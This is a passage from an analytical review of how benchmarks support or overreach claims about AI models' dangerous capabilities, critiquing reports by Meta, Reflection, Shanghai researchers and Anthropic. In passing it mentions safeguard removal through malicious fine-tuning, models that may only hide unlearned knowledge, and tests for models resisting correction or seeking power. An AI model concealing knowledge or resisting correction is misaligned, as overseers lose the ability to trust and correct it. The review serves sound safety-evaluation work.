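In the first equation, ability k of model j depends on the model's number of parameters, nⱼ, and on a part, uₖⱼ, that size doesn't explain. In the second, the model's score on test i depends on its abilities, weighted by how much the test draws on each, and on an error, eᵢⱼ. If a test has a confusing format, the error term can absorb the effect, so the model's estimated ability doesn't have to fall.

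Apart from scaling constants, Kearns calculates each bᵢⱼ from a raw score s as log[(s − c)/(1 − s)], where c is the score expected from guessing. On questions with two options, 75% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 2.2. This allows for the way scores typically rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as models grow.

Kearns fitted the structured model to the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes logic puzzles, counting and detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by leaving out model size.

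The results don't fully support this. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. Transforming the scores therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size improved two statistics that balance fit against complexity, but it made the measures of absolute fit slightly worse.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on new tests, using each of the 19 sets in turn as the new test. Each time, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 sets, used the lowest 80% of scores on the new test to learn how scores related to those abilities, and then predicted the top 20%.

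| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% of scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of its average advantage came from one set, on sequences of events. The much larger improvement over size alone is more convincing evidence that scores contain useful information beyond size.

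All of these predictions were from one set of multiple-choice questions to another, so they don't show that the estimated abilities predict anything outside the benchmark. To apply the method to a dangerous capability, evaluators would need outcomes for many models, such as novices' success in a laboratory when using each model. They would also need the models' sizes, which developers of leading models often don't disclose.

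### Freiesleben's nomological networks

Freiesleben argues that researchers should start with a theory of the capability. Following Cronbach and Meehl, he wants them to write down a nomological network before designing a benchmark. It specifies which tasks make up the capability, which other capabilities it should correlate with, and which it should be independent of. The researchers then

1. build a benchmark for each task and check that its questions are representative and independent of the models' training data;
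2. combine the task scores into a score for the capability;
3. check whether the scores correlate as the theory predicts;
4. revise the theory or the benchmarks if they don't.

A theory of laboratory troubleshooting might predict that models with high virology scores are better at diagnosing failed beer fermentations than other models of equal general ability, and that their advice helps novices complete harmless procedures. If "can answer written questions of this type" were the better description, there would be no reason to expect the advice to help novices. Researchers can therefore use the theory to decide where to look for differences between the two descriptions.

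Freiesleben prefers this network approach to Borsboom's causal account, which requires the capability to exist inside the model and cause its scores. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow tasks such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but he thinks they are far from finding them for reasoning. The network approach requires only that the capability have defined relations to other capabilities and to observable results.

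Finding a good network is the hard part. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which uses words like "reasoning" in close to their ordinary sense, though he accepts that it may not fit language models. If the scores don't fit the theory, then the theory, the benchmarks, or both could be wrong. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. That is a reasonable first guess, but researchers who always blamed the benchmarks could never discover that their theory was wrong.

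A network doesn't remove Goodman's problem either. Its relationships come from people or from models already tested, and they might not hold for a new kind of model. But a network makes more predictions than a single correlation, so researchers have more chances to find a mistake.

### Reynolds's audit of the joins

Reynolds examines arguments that combine several studies. Suppose one study finds that models with high virology scores give good written advice, and another finds that novices who receive good advice are more likely to complete a laboratory procedure. An evaluator might conclude that high-scoring models help novices succeed, but this follows only if the outcome measured in the first study matches the starting conditions of the second. Reynolds's audit compares the two on five points.

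| | Advice in the first study | Advice in the second study |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model's written answer | A virologist's spoken explanation |
| Population of cases | Failures that experts described | Failures that novices encountered |
| Conditions | One question and one answer | Several days of conversation |
| Outcome | Experts' rating of accuracy | Novices' rating of helpfulness |
| Period | Models from 2025 | Conversations from 2019 |

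In this invented case, the studies share little more than the phrase "good advice". The evaluator needs further evidence to connect them, such as a study in which novices consult the models.

Even if all five points match, the conclusion can be wrong. Let B be a model's benchmark score, D whether its advice is wrong, and Z whether a novice acts on wrong advice. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B).

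The first study gives the chance of wrong advice at each benchmark score, P(D | B). The second gives the chance that novices act on wrong advice, P(Z | D), averaged over all the models. The formula requires that chance at each score, P(Z | D, B), because novices may find some models' mistakes harder to spot.

Suppose a high-scoring model gives 10 wrong answers in 100 and a low-scoring one gives 40. Novices notice 40 of these 50 mistakes, or 80%. An evaluator who applied this average to both models would expect novices to act on 2 wrong answers from the high-scoring model and 8 from the low-scoring one. But if the high-scoring model's mistakes are more plausible, novices might notice only 3 of its 10 and 37 of the other model's 40. They would then act on 7 wrong answers from the high-scoring model and 3 from the low-scoring one. The evaluator would have ranked the two models in the wrong order,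 even though the error counts and the 80% average were correct.

An evaluator can find mismatches on the five points by comparing descriptions of the studies, but finding a problem like the plausible mistakes takes knowledge of the subject. Reynolds acknowledges this, and also acknowledges that an evaluator could keep narrowing a claim until it passes. The audit's worked example about legal research uses invented results, and Reynolds says researchers still need to test whether audits improve decisions.

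### Whether a theory of the capability has to come first

Freiesleben argues partly against Kane's approach, which Reynolds uses. He objects that evaluators can write an argument from a score to a capability without explaining what the capability is, so two evaluators could each argue carefully and still have different capabilities in mind. He thinks this matters most for contested ideas such as reasoning, whose meaning researchers need to clarify before they can judge the inferences.

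Reynolds replies that the audit doesn't try to define reasoning or show that a model has it. A law firm can check a sample of its own documents to find out how often a legal assistant makes mistakes, without deciding whether the assistant can reason. And even a well-supported theory of reasoning wouldn't show that lawyers catch the assistant's mistakes.

Reynolds also cites a study in which Jung and colleagues gave language models psychological tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people. The scores correlated with one another much as theory predicted. But the models' ranking by score did not match their ranking by behavior in related tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. A network based only on correlations between tests would not have revealed this mismatch. Freiesleben's might, because he requires a check against real outcomes when a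 score stands in for a real-world ability.

The two approaches can be complementary, as Freiesleben accepts. Freiesleben also notes that Kane himself expected inferences about theoretical constructs to need a network. Reynolds seems right that evaluators need no theory of the capability to test whether a model helps novices complete a particular harmless procedure. But nobody can observe the corresponding outcome for a real pathogen. To extend the result to that case, evaluators need some account of which abilities the two procedures share, and here Freiesleben's argument is stronger.

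### Tests that could separate the rival descriptions

Evaluators can change the format of the questions, for example by removing the list of possible answers from a virology test or having a novice describe each failure in ordinary words. If a model can only answer questions in the original format, its score should fall sharply. The new format may also be harder for everyone, so virologists should take both versions. If the model's score falls from 45% to 15% while the virologists' score falls only from 22% to 20%, the model probably depended on the format.

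Evaluators should compare the answers question by question as well as on average. Reynolds describes data from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, scores on individual questions moved by an average of 6.8 percentage points, but the average score moved by only 0.7 points because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

Evaluators could also train models on one ability but not the other, as Shibaev and colleagues did with programming tasks. They could train one copy of a model on written virology questions and another on conversations in which experts help beginners with harmless laboratory work. They would then test both copies on new written questions and on how well each helps novices in a laboratory. If the first copy improves only on the questions, a higher score doesn't guarantee more help. If the second helps novices more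 but scores no better, the benchmark can miss an increase in capability. If both copies improve on both tests, that is evidence of a common ability, at least for models trained in these ways.

Removing specific knowledge can test the general-ability explanation. Li and colleagues designed WMDP partly for such experiments. Suppose evaluators make a model unlearn virology and confirm that its scores in mathematics, programming and general science haven't changed. If general ability alone explains its usefulness to novices, it should help them as much as before. If the virology score and the help both fall, both probably depend on knowledge of virology. Evaluators would also have to check that the model has lost the knowledge and hasn't just stopped revealing it, for instance by measuring how quickly a little further training restores it.

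Finally, evaluators can register their predictions before testing new models. Reynolds recommends stating which results would support the claim, defeat it, or leave it unresolved. In the invented legal example, the firm accepts an error rate of up to 3% and requires 95% confidence. One error in 200 documents supports the claim because the upper bound is 2.35%. Two errors leave it unresolved, with an upper bound of 3.11%. Eighteen errors defeat it because even the lower bound is 5.90%.

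A claim that a benchmark identifies capable models has to be tested on new models, preferably from developers or model families not involved in choosing the pass mark. Running one model a thousand times gives a precise result for that model but doesn't show whether scores predict capability in others. The new models should also include some for which the rival descriptions predict different results, such as a specialised biology model or one trained heavily on exam questions, because another twenty general-purpose chatbots might fit both descriptions as well as the first twenty did.

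## How evaluation reports claim more than they tested

A developer can draw too broad a conclusion from any benchmark, even a carefully validated one. Most benchmarks have had little validation, and some evaluation reports draw conclusions that contradict the limitations they list.

### Audits of benchmarks and reports

Bean and colleagues conducted the review of 445 language-model benchmarks mentioned earlier. They began with 46,114 papers from six conferences on machine learning and language processing, narrowed them to 522 with a keyword search and a language model, and had 29 experts select and assess the final 445. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Some evidence of validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and 16.0% used statistical tests or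 estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The 53.4% is generous, because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The reviewers' judgements also varied, with an average kappa of only 0.52 on the 46 papers that two of them assessed. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it doesn't describe the private tests that developers commission for dangerous capabilities.

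*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, examines the biological evaluations in eight developers' public reports. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common were the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and WMDP. Ho and Berg consider the virology test much more informative than the other two because it targets practical know-how. LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA questions require a model to find an error that the question writers put into a published protocol, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

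Ho and Berg often couldn't tell what the other kinds of evaluation had measured. They found no published information about biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. They concluded that developers had not produced strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that the results made this risk plausible and hard to rule out.

Ho and Berg's audit relies on public documents from before mid-June 2025 and on their judgement of which questions resemble laboratory work. Parts of it are out of date. xAI published virology scores for Grok Code Fast 1 two months later, and Active Site has since run the kind of laboratory trial that Ho and Berg thought was probably necessary to answer sceptics.

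### From a part to the named whole

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is about an openly released 32-billion-parameter model that writes and analyses code. Meta concludes in the summary that the model "does not pose additional frontier risks" beyond those that already exist. This conclusion covers chemical weapons, but the only chemistry test Meta lists is WMDP's set of 408 multiple-choice questions.

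The model scored 64.6% on those questions, the lowest of the four models compared. WMDP excludes the most sensitive chemistry, so the result supports only the claim that the model knows no more than three other open models about the less sensitive chemistry WMDP covers. It provides very little evidence about whether the model could help someone carry out a synthesis or correct a failed one.

Meta acknowledges that its tests focus on biological agents and don't cover every capability that could help an attacker. In the introduction, it writes only that releasing the model is "unlikely to meaningfully increase risks". The introduction's wording is easier to defend, but someone who reads only the summary won't see it.

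Meta's cybersecurity evidence comes closer to supporting its conclusion. Meta wants to rule out, among other scenarios, an automated attack that takes over a well-protected corporate network. It gave the model ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security testers, told the model what kinds of vulnerability were present, and supplied the answer whenever the model failed a step. The model had ten attempts at each machine and never took one over. A corporate network should be harder, so this is decent evidence that the model couldn't complete such an attack with the tools it had. Meta notes that it did not test a full corporate network and that its tests underrepresent cloud systems and long campaigns.

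Reflection, the company that developed Beam, also relied on WMDP for chemistry. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates the model's effect on chemical risk as "Limited" because of its WMDP results and an outside evaluation, and concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". Because of what WMDP leaves out, it can't show whether Beam's knowledge stops at that level. The outside evaluation may have addressed this, but the report's chemistry section doesn't give that evaluation's results.

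### From knowledge to practical ability

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested 18 models. All of them beat the expert baseline of 60.5% on WMDP's biology questions. That baseline comes from two experts who answered without references. From these scores, the researchers inferred that hazardous knowledge could be readily accessible, "effectively lowering barriers for threat actors of all skill levels".

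One of the smallest models, Qwen-2.5-7b-instruct, scored 73.5% on the same questions. It did much worse at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, scoring 8.9% on BioLP-Bench, where experts scored 38.4%, and 19.4% on ProtocolQA, where experts scored 79.0%. A beginner with a failed experiment would probably get little useful advice from this model, despite its score on the hazardous biology questions.

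The Shanghai researchers' list of limitations includes a strong argument against their inference. They cite earlier findings that GPT-4 answered 60% to 75% of WMDP correctly, while a range of models gave people no significant advantage over the internet alone. Their results support the claim that current models answer more of these questions correctly than two experts did from memory.

Their cybersecurity results also separate knowledge from practice. CyberMetric tests knowledge of cybersecurity, while PACEbench has models attack simulated systems.

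| Model | CyberMetric | PACEbench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 74.5% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.9% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.6% | 13.3% |

The researchers tested some models both with and without extended reasoning, which gave 21 sets of results. In eleven of these, the model scored zero on PACEbench, which tests attacks, despite scoring between 83.0% and 88.9% on CyberMetric, which tests knowledge. Mistral Small had the lowest CyberMetric score but scored above zero on PACEbench.

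Developers can also draw opposite conclusions from almost the same knowledge score. Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's chemistry questions, which Reflection describes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* as "limited WMDP-related capabilities". Qwen-3-8b scored 61.8% in the Shanghai tests, where the researchers listed it among the models that exceed the expert baseline of 43.3%. They took the high scores as a sign that dangerous chemical knowledge could be widely accessible. Each question has four options, so a model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score about 62.5%. Whether that is a lot or a little depends on what an attacker needs to know, which neither comparison establishes.

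### From a bare model to a model with tools

LitQA2, another part of LAB-Bench, consists of questions that usually require access to a specific scientific paper. The Shanghai researchers ran it without tools, and the best model scored 42.7%, compared with 70% for experts. Meta ran it both with and without a tool for searching the relevant papers. Scores rose dramatically with the tool, and this was the only LAB-Bench test on which models outperformed experts. Meta's tool made the search easier because its collection contained every paper the questions were about. Still, the result without tools supports only a claim about what models can answer unaided.

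In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai researchers say that four of their biology tests were designed for models with tools, and they advise readers to interpret the scores with caution. They also say they made little effort to elicit the models' best performance, and that better elicitation might already push some models past the report's warning threshold for laboratory troubleshooting.

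In its cybersecurity tests, Meta gave models 15 minutes per attempt and two basic tools, which let them run system commands and Python code. Meta justifies the time limit by noting that successful attempts usually finish much sooner. That may hold for these models and tasks, but the ten models McFadyen and colleagues tested on cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Meta accepts that better tools might reveal more capability.

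Meta also left out malicious fine-tuning, in which someone trains the model further to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful abilities. It assumed that attackers would not be experts in developing language models. But anyone can download an open model, so one skilled person could retrain it and share the result with people who lack that skill. Developers usually can't withdraw an open model after releasing it. The tests therefore support a claim only about the model as Meta released it, used with two basic tools.

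Even the way a developer scores answers can understate a model's ability. For WMDP's chemistry questions, Reflection compared the probabilities that Beam assigned to the four answer letters and counted the most probable one as its answer. Beam therefore could not reason before answering, although Reflection had trained it extensively to do so. Its score of 62.4% may underestimate what it can do for an ordinary user.

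Average scores can also understate capability. Beam averaged 27.9% on ABC-Bench's screening-evasion task, eleventh among 13 models. When Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each problem, Beam's score rose to 51.6% and it ranked fifth. The higher score matters more if an attacker could recognise the best attempt.

### From no result to no capability

Reflection also ran a trial with people, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. An outside company recruited 20 people without a scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only their assigned model. An expert then scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria, and the trial involved no laboratory work.

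| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | About 4 | 56 |

After a trial of Beam and Kimi K3, Reflection concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". But the report doesn't describe a control group that worked without a model, so the trial could compare the two models but couldn't measure the uplift from either.

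The scores aren't clear evidence that uplift is absent, either. One of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored 56. If a similar person would have scored zero without a model, Kimi K3 may have helped that participant a great deal, but the participant may also have already known something useful. With one such result in ten, a standard 95% interval for the share of similar people who would do as well runs from under 1% to about 45%.

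Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small, that the results were not statistically significant, and that the trial was only one part of its evidence. However, it gives the small sample and the outlying score as reasons to conclude that there was no material uplift, when they are reasons to leave the question open. At most, the trial shows that Beam's users did no better than Kimi K3's users on this task. Even the difference in means depends almost entirely on one participant, without whom Kimi K3's mean would fall from 6.6 to about 1.1.

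The Shanghai researchers do something similar in cybersecurity. Their framework has "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which no model should cross. In the summary of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, they state that no model they tested crosses the yellow line for cyber offence, but they later write that they can't rule out that leading models have crossed it.

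These statements are compatible only if "yellow line" means two different things. In the summary, it is a benchmark score that no model reached. In the later passage, it is a real ability to carry out certain attacks, which the benchmark might fail to detect. The researchers also chose this score after seeing the results, so the fact that no model reached it is weak evidence of safety.

Meta was more careful with its tests of whether its model resists correction or seeks power. It said the tests found nothing concerning, but left out the results because it considered the research too immature to interpret meaningfully. If the research is that immature, the lack of concerning findings shouldn't reassure anyone.

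### From no worse than other models to no added risk

Meta and Reflection both ask whether their model adds to the danger from open models that people can already download. This comparison is reasonable when deciding whether to release a model, since an attacker gains little from one that is no better than the alternatives, but it doesn't show whether the model has a dangerous capability. On a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, for example, all 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference score of 31%. Beam scored highest, at 61.0%, just ahead of a rival at 60.7%.

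Meta compared its model with three others and concluded that it consistently performed at or below their level in biology and chemistry. But on BioLP-Bench, Meta's model scored 17.7%, above Qwen3-Coder's 12.5%, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 25.0%. A more accurate claim would be that Meta's model didn't beat the best of the three on this test.

Comparisons like this also let the acceptable score rise with each release. Suppose developers release any model that scores no more than three percentage points above the best open model on a virology test. Ten releases could raise the best score from 40% to 70%, even though each developer could truthfully say that its model added little. OpenAI's policy avoids this by comparing models with the tools available in 2021.

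A comparison with other models also assumes that somebody has assessed the danger from those models. A model can be no more dangerous than Qwen3-Coder and still be dangerous, and Qwen3-Coder comes from Alibaba, one of the four developers for which Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations in June 2025.

### From many benchmarks to a complete assessment

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, by researchers in Shanghai, describes its work as a "comprehensive assessment" of frontier risks. It covers seven areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and self-replication, but it also lists important omissions. In cybersecurity, the researchers had no time or resources to test advanced social engineering or the writing of malicious software. In biology, they left out autonomous research and the use of specialised biological tools because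 no standard benchmarks existed.

Choosing risks for which benchmarks already exist is practical, but it can leave out the risks that researchers understand least. "Comprehensive" would accurately describe coverage of the benchmarks available in mid-2025, but not coverage of everything a model might do to help an attacker.

Reflection's biological evidence has a different weakness, which is that several of its tests share a source and a format. The evidence comes from seven tests of Beam (four of knowledge, two with software tools and one of refusals) and Reflection's trial with people. At least five of the seven tests came from SecureBio, and three of them use the same kind of multiple-choice question. If that format overstates or understates what models can do, it will probably distort all three scores in the same direction. Evaluators should therefore not treat three high scores as three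 independent pieces of evidence.

Prandi and colleagues' study of 194,955 questions illustrated that a large number of questions can be weak evidence of broad coverage, and the same is true of a large number of evaluations. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They credit Anthropic with being more thorough, but found that developers' evaluations barely tested whether someone could gain access to a laboratory. An attacker with excellent advice might still fail to gain access, so tests that omit this step can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

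### Why precaution needs less evidence

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These safeguards are meant for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not claim to have shown that Opus 4 could do this. It called the safeguards a "precautionary and provisional action" and wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", in a passage that Ho and Berg quote.

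Ho and Berg thought this decision largely justified, even though they considered the evidence for the capability weak. These judgments are consistent because a precaution is worth taking when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. If p is the probability that a model has the capability, L is the loss that safeguards would prevent if it does, and c is the cost of the safeguards, a developer should add them when pL > c. If L is 100 times as large as c, any probability above 1% is enough to justify them.

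In the earlier example of 100 models, a model that passed the benchmark had a 37% chance of having the capability. That is far too uncertain to report the capability as either present or absent, but it easily justifies the precaution. A model that failed still had a 2% chance. Given these costs, the developer should add safeguards there too, unless it has further evidence that the model is safe.

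A developer that adds safeguards for one threshold may still have to claim that its model hasn't reached the next. In the version of Anthropic's policy discussed earlier, the next threshold is for helping state programmes. Suppose a developer treats a model as having crossed the lower threshold because it can't rule this out, but decides that the model hasn't crossed the higher one. The first decision needs only enough doubt to make safeguards worthwhile, but the second means releasing the model without the additional safeguards. To justify that, the developer needs strong evidence that the model can't help a state programme, and admitting uncertainty about the lower threshold doesn't provide it.

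Readers can also mistake a precaution for a finding. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* cites Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4, along with a similar decision by OpenAI, as a sign that risks are changing faster than evaluations can track. The paper mentions that Anthropic acted partly as a precaution. But a decision made because the evidence was unclear can't add much to that evidence, and other developers should not count it as an independent result.

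### Why developers withhold detail

Developers have a good reason not to publish everything about their tests, because a detailed list of questions and correct answers could help someone make a weapon. But withholding details can make a result hard to interpret. Ho and Berg describe a trial in which Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. That threshold makes sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not say whether they can. It also withheld the scoring criteria.

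Ho and Berg accept that the criteria might be dangerous to publish, but they see little danger in disclosing the range of possible scores, how developers elicited a model's abilities, or who did the red-teaming. They note that a developer might underreport a model's capabilities or test it too lightly, because a worrying result would mean more restrictions. They would trust outside evaluators more, but those evaluators often don't get access to a model before its release.

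Secrecy can affect the test as well as the report. The experts who wrote the scoring criteria for Reflection's trial left out several key indicators so that the criteria wouldn't help an attacker. As a result, participants' scores didn't depend on whether they got those parts of a plan right. This was probably a sensible choice, but it means that a score measures only part of what makes a plan workable.

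McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer can remove sensitive details from its public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers still have to take the withheld details on trust, but they no longer rely only on the company that wants to release the model.

They also attribute some missing information to oversight. Developers often write these reports on tight commercial schedules, with several teams contributing, and a checklist can help them avoid accidental omissions.

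### What reports are asked to disclose

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They point out that these tests are a key part of developers' own safety policies, of voluntary commitments to the White House and of the EU's Code of Practice, yet no widely used standard existed for reporting them. STREAM's summary checklist has 28 items.

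| Subject | Items | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | The threat model, and which results would rule a capability in or out |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, and which safeguards were active |
| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty in the scores, and the number of runs |
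| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were, and how their test differed |
| Interpretation | 5 | What would prove the conclusion wrong, and any notable disagreements |

Some items are alternatives. For example, developers that use human graders answer different questions from those that use model graders. An appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies.

Several items would make overreach harder, including those discussed earlier on active safeguards and the timing of score thresholds. A developer that also had to link its overall conclusion to specific results would find it harder to justify a claim about chemical weapons with only one chemistry test.

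Reflection's biology section contains much of this information, including the number of questions in each benchmark, the scoring rules, the number of runs, the experts' scores, and a separate discussion of each test's limits. But it doesn't specify which results, if any, would have changed the "Limited" rating, which Beam received even though it beat the expert reference scores on all four knowledge tests.

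McCaslin and colleagues emphasise that STREAM rates the quality of reporting, not that of the tests or the conclusions drawn from them. A developer could answer every applicable question and still infer from 20 people's plans that its model gives novices no material help. But readers could then check that inference. Reflection described its trial in enough detail for readers to notice that every participant had access to a model.
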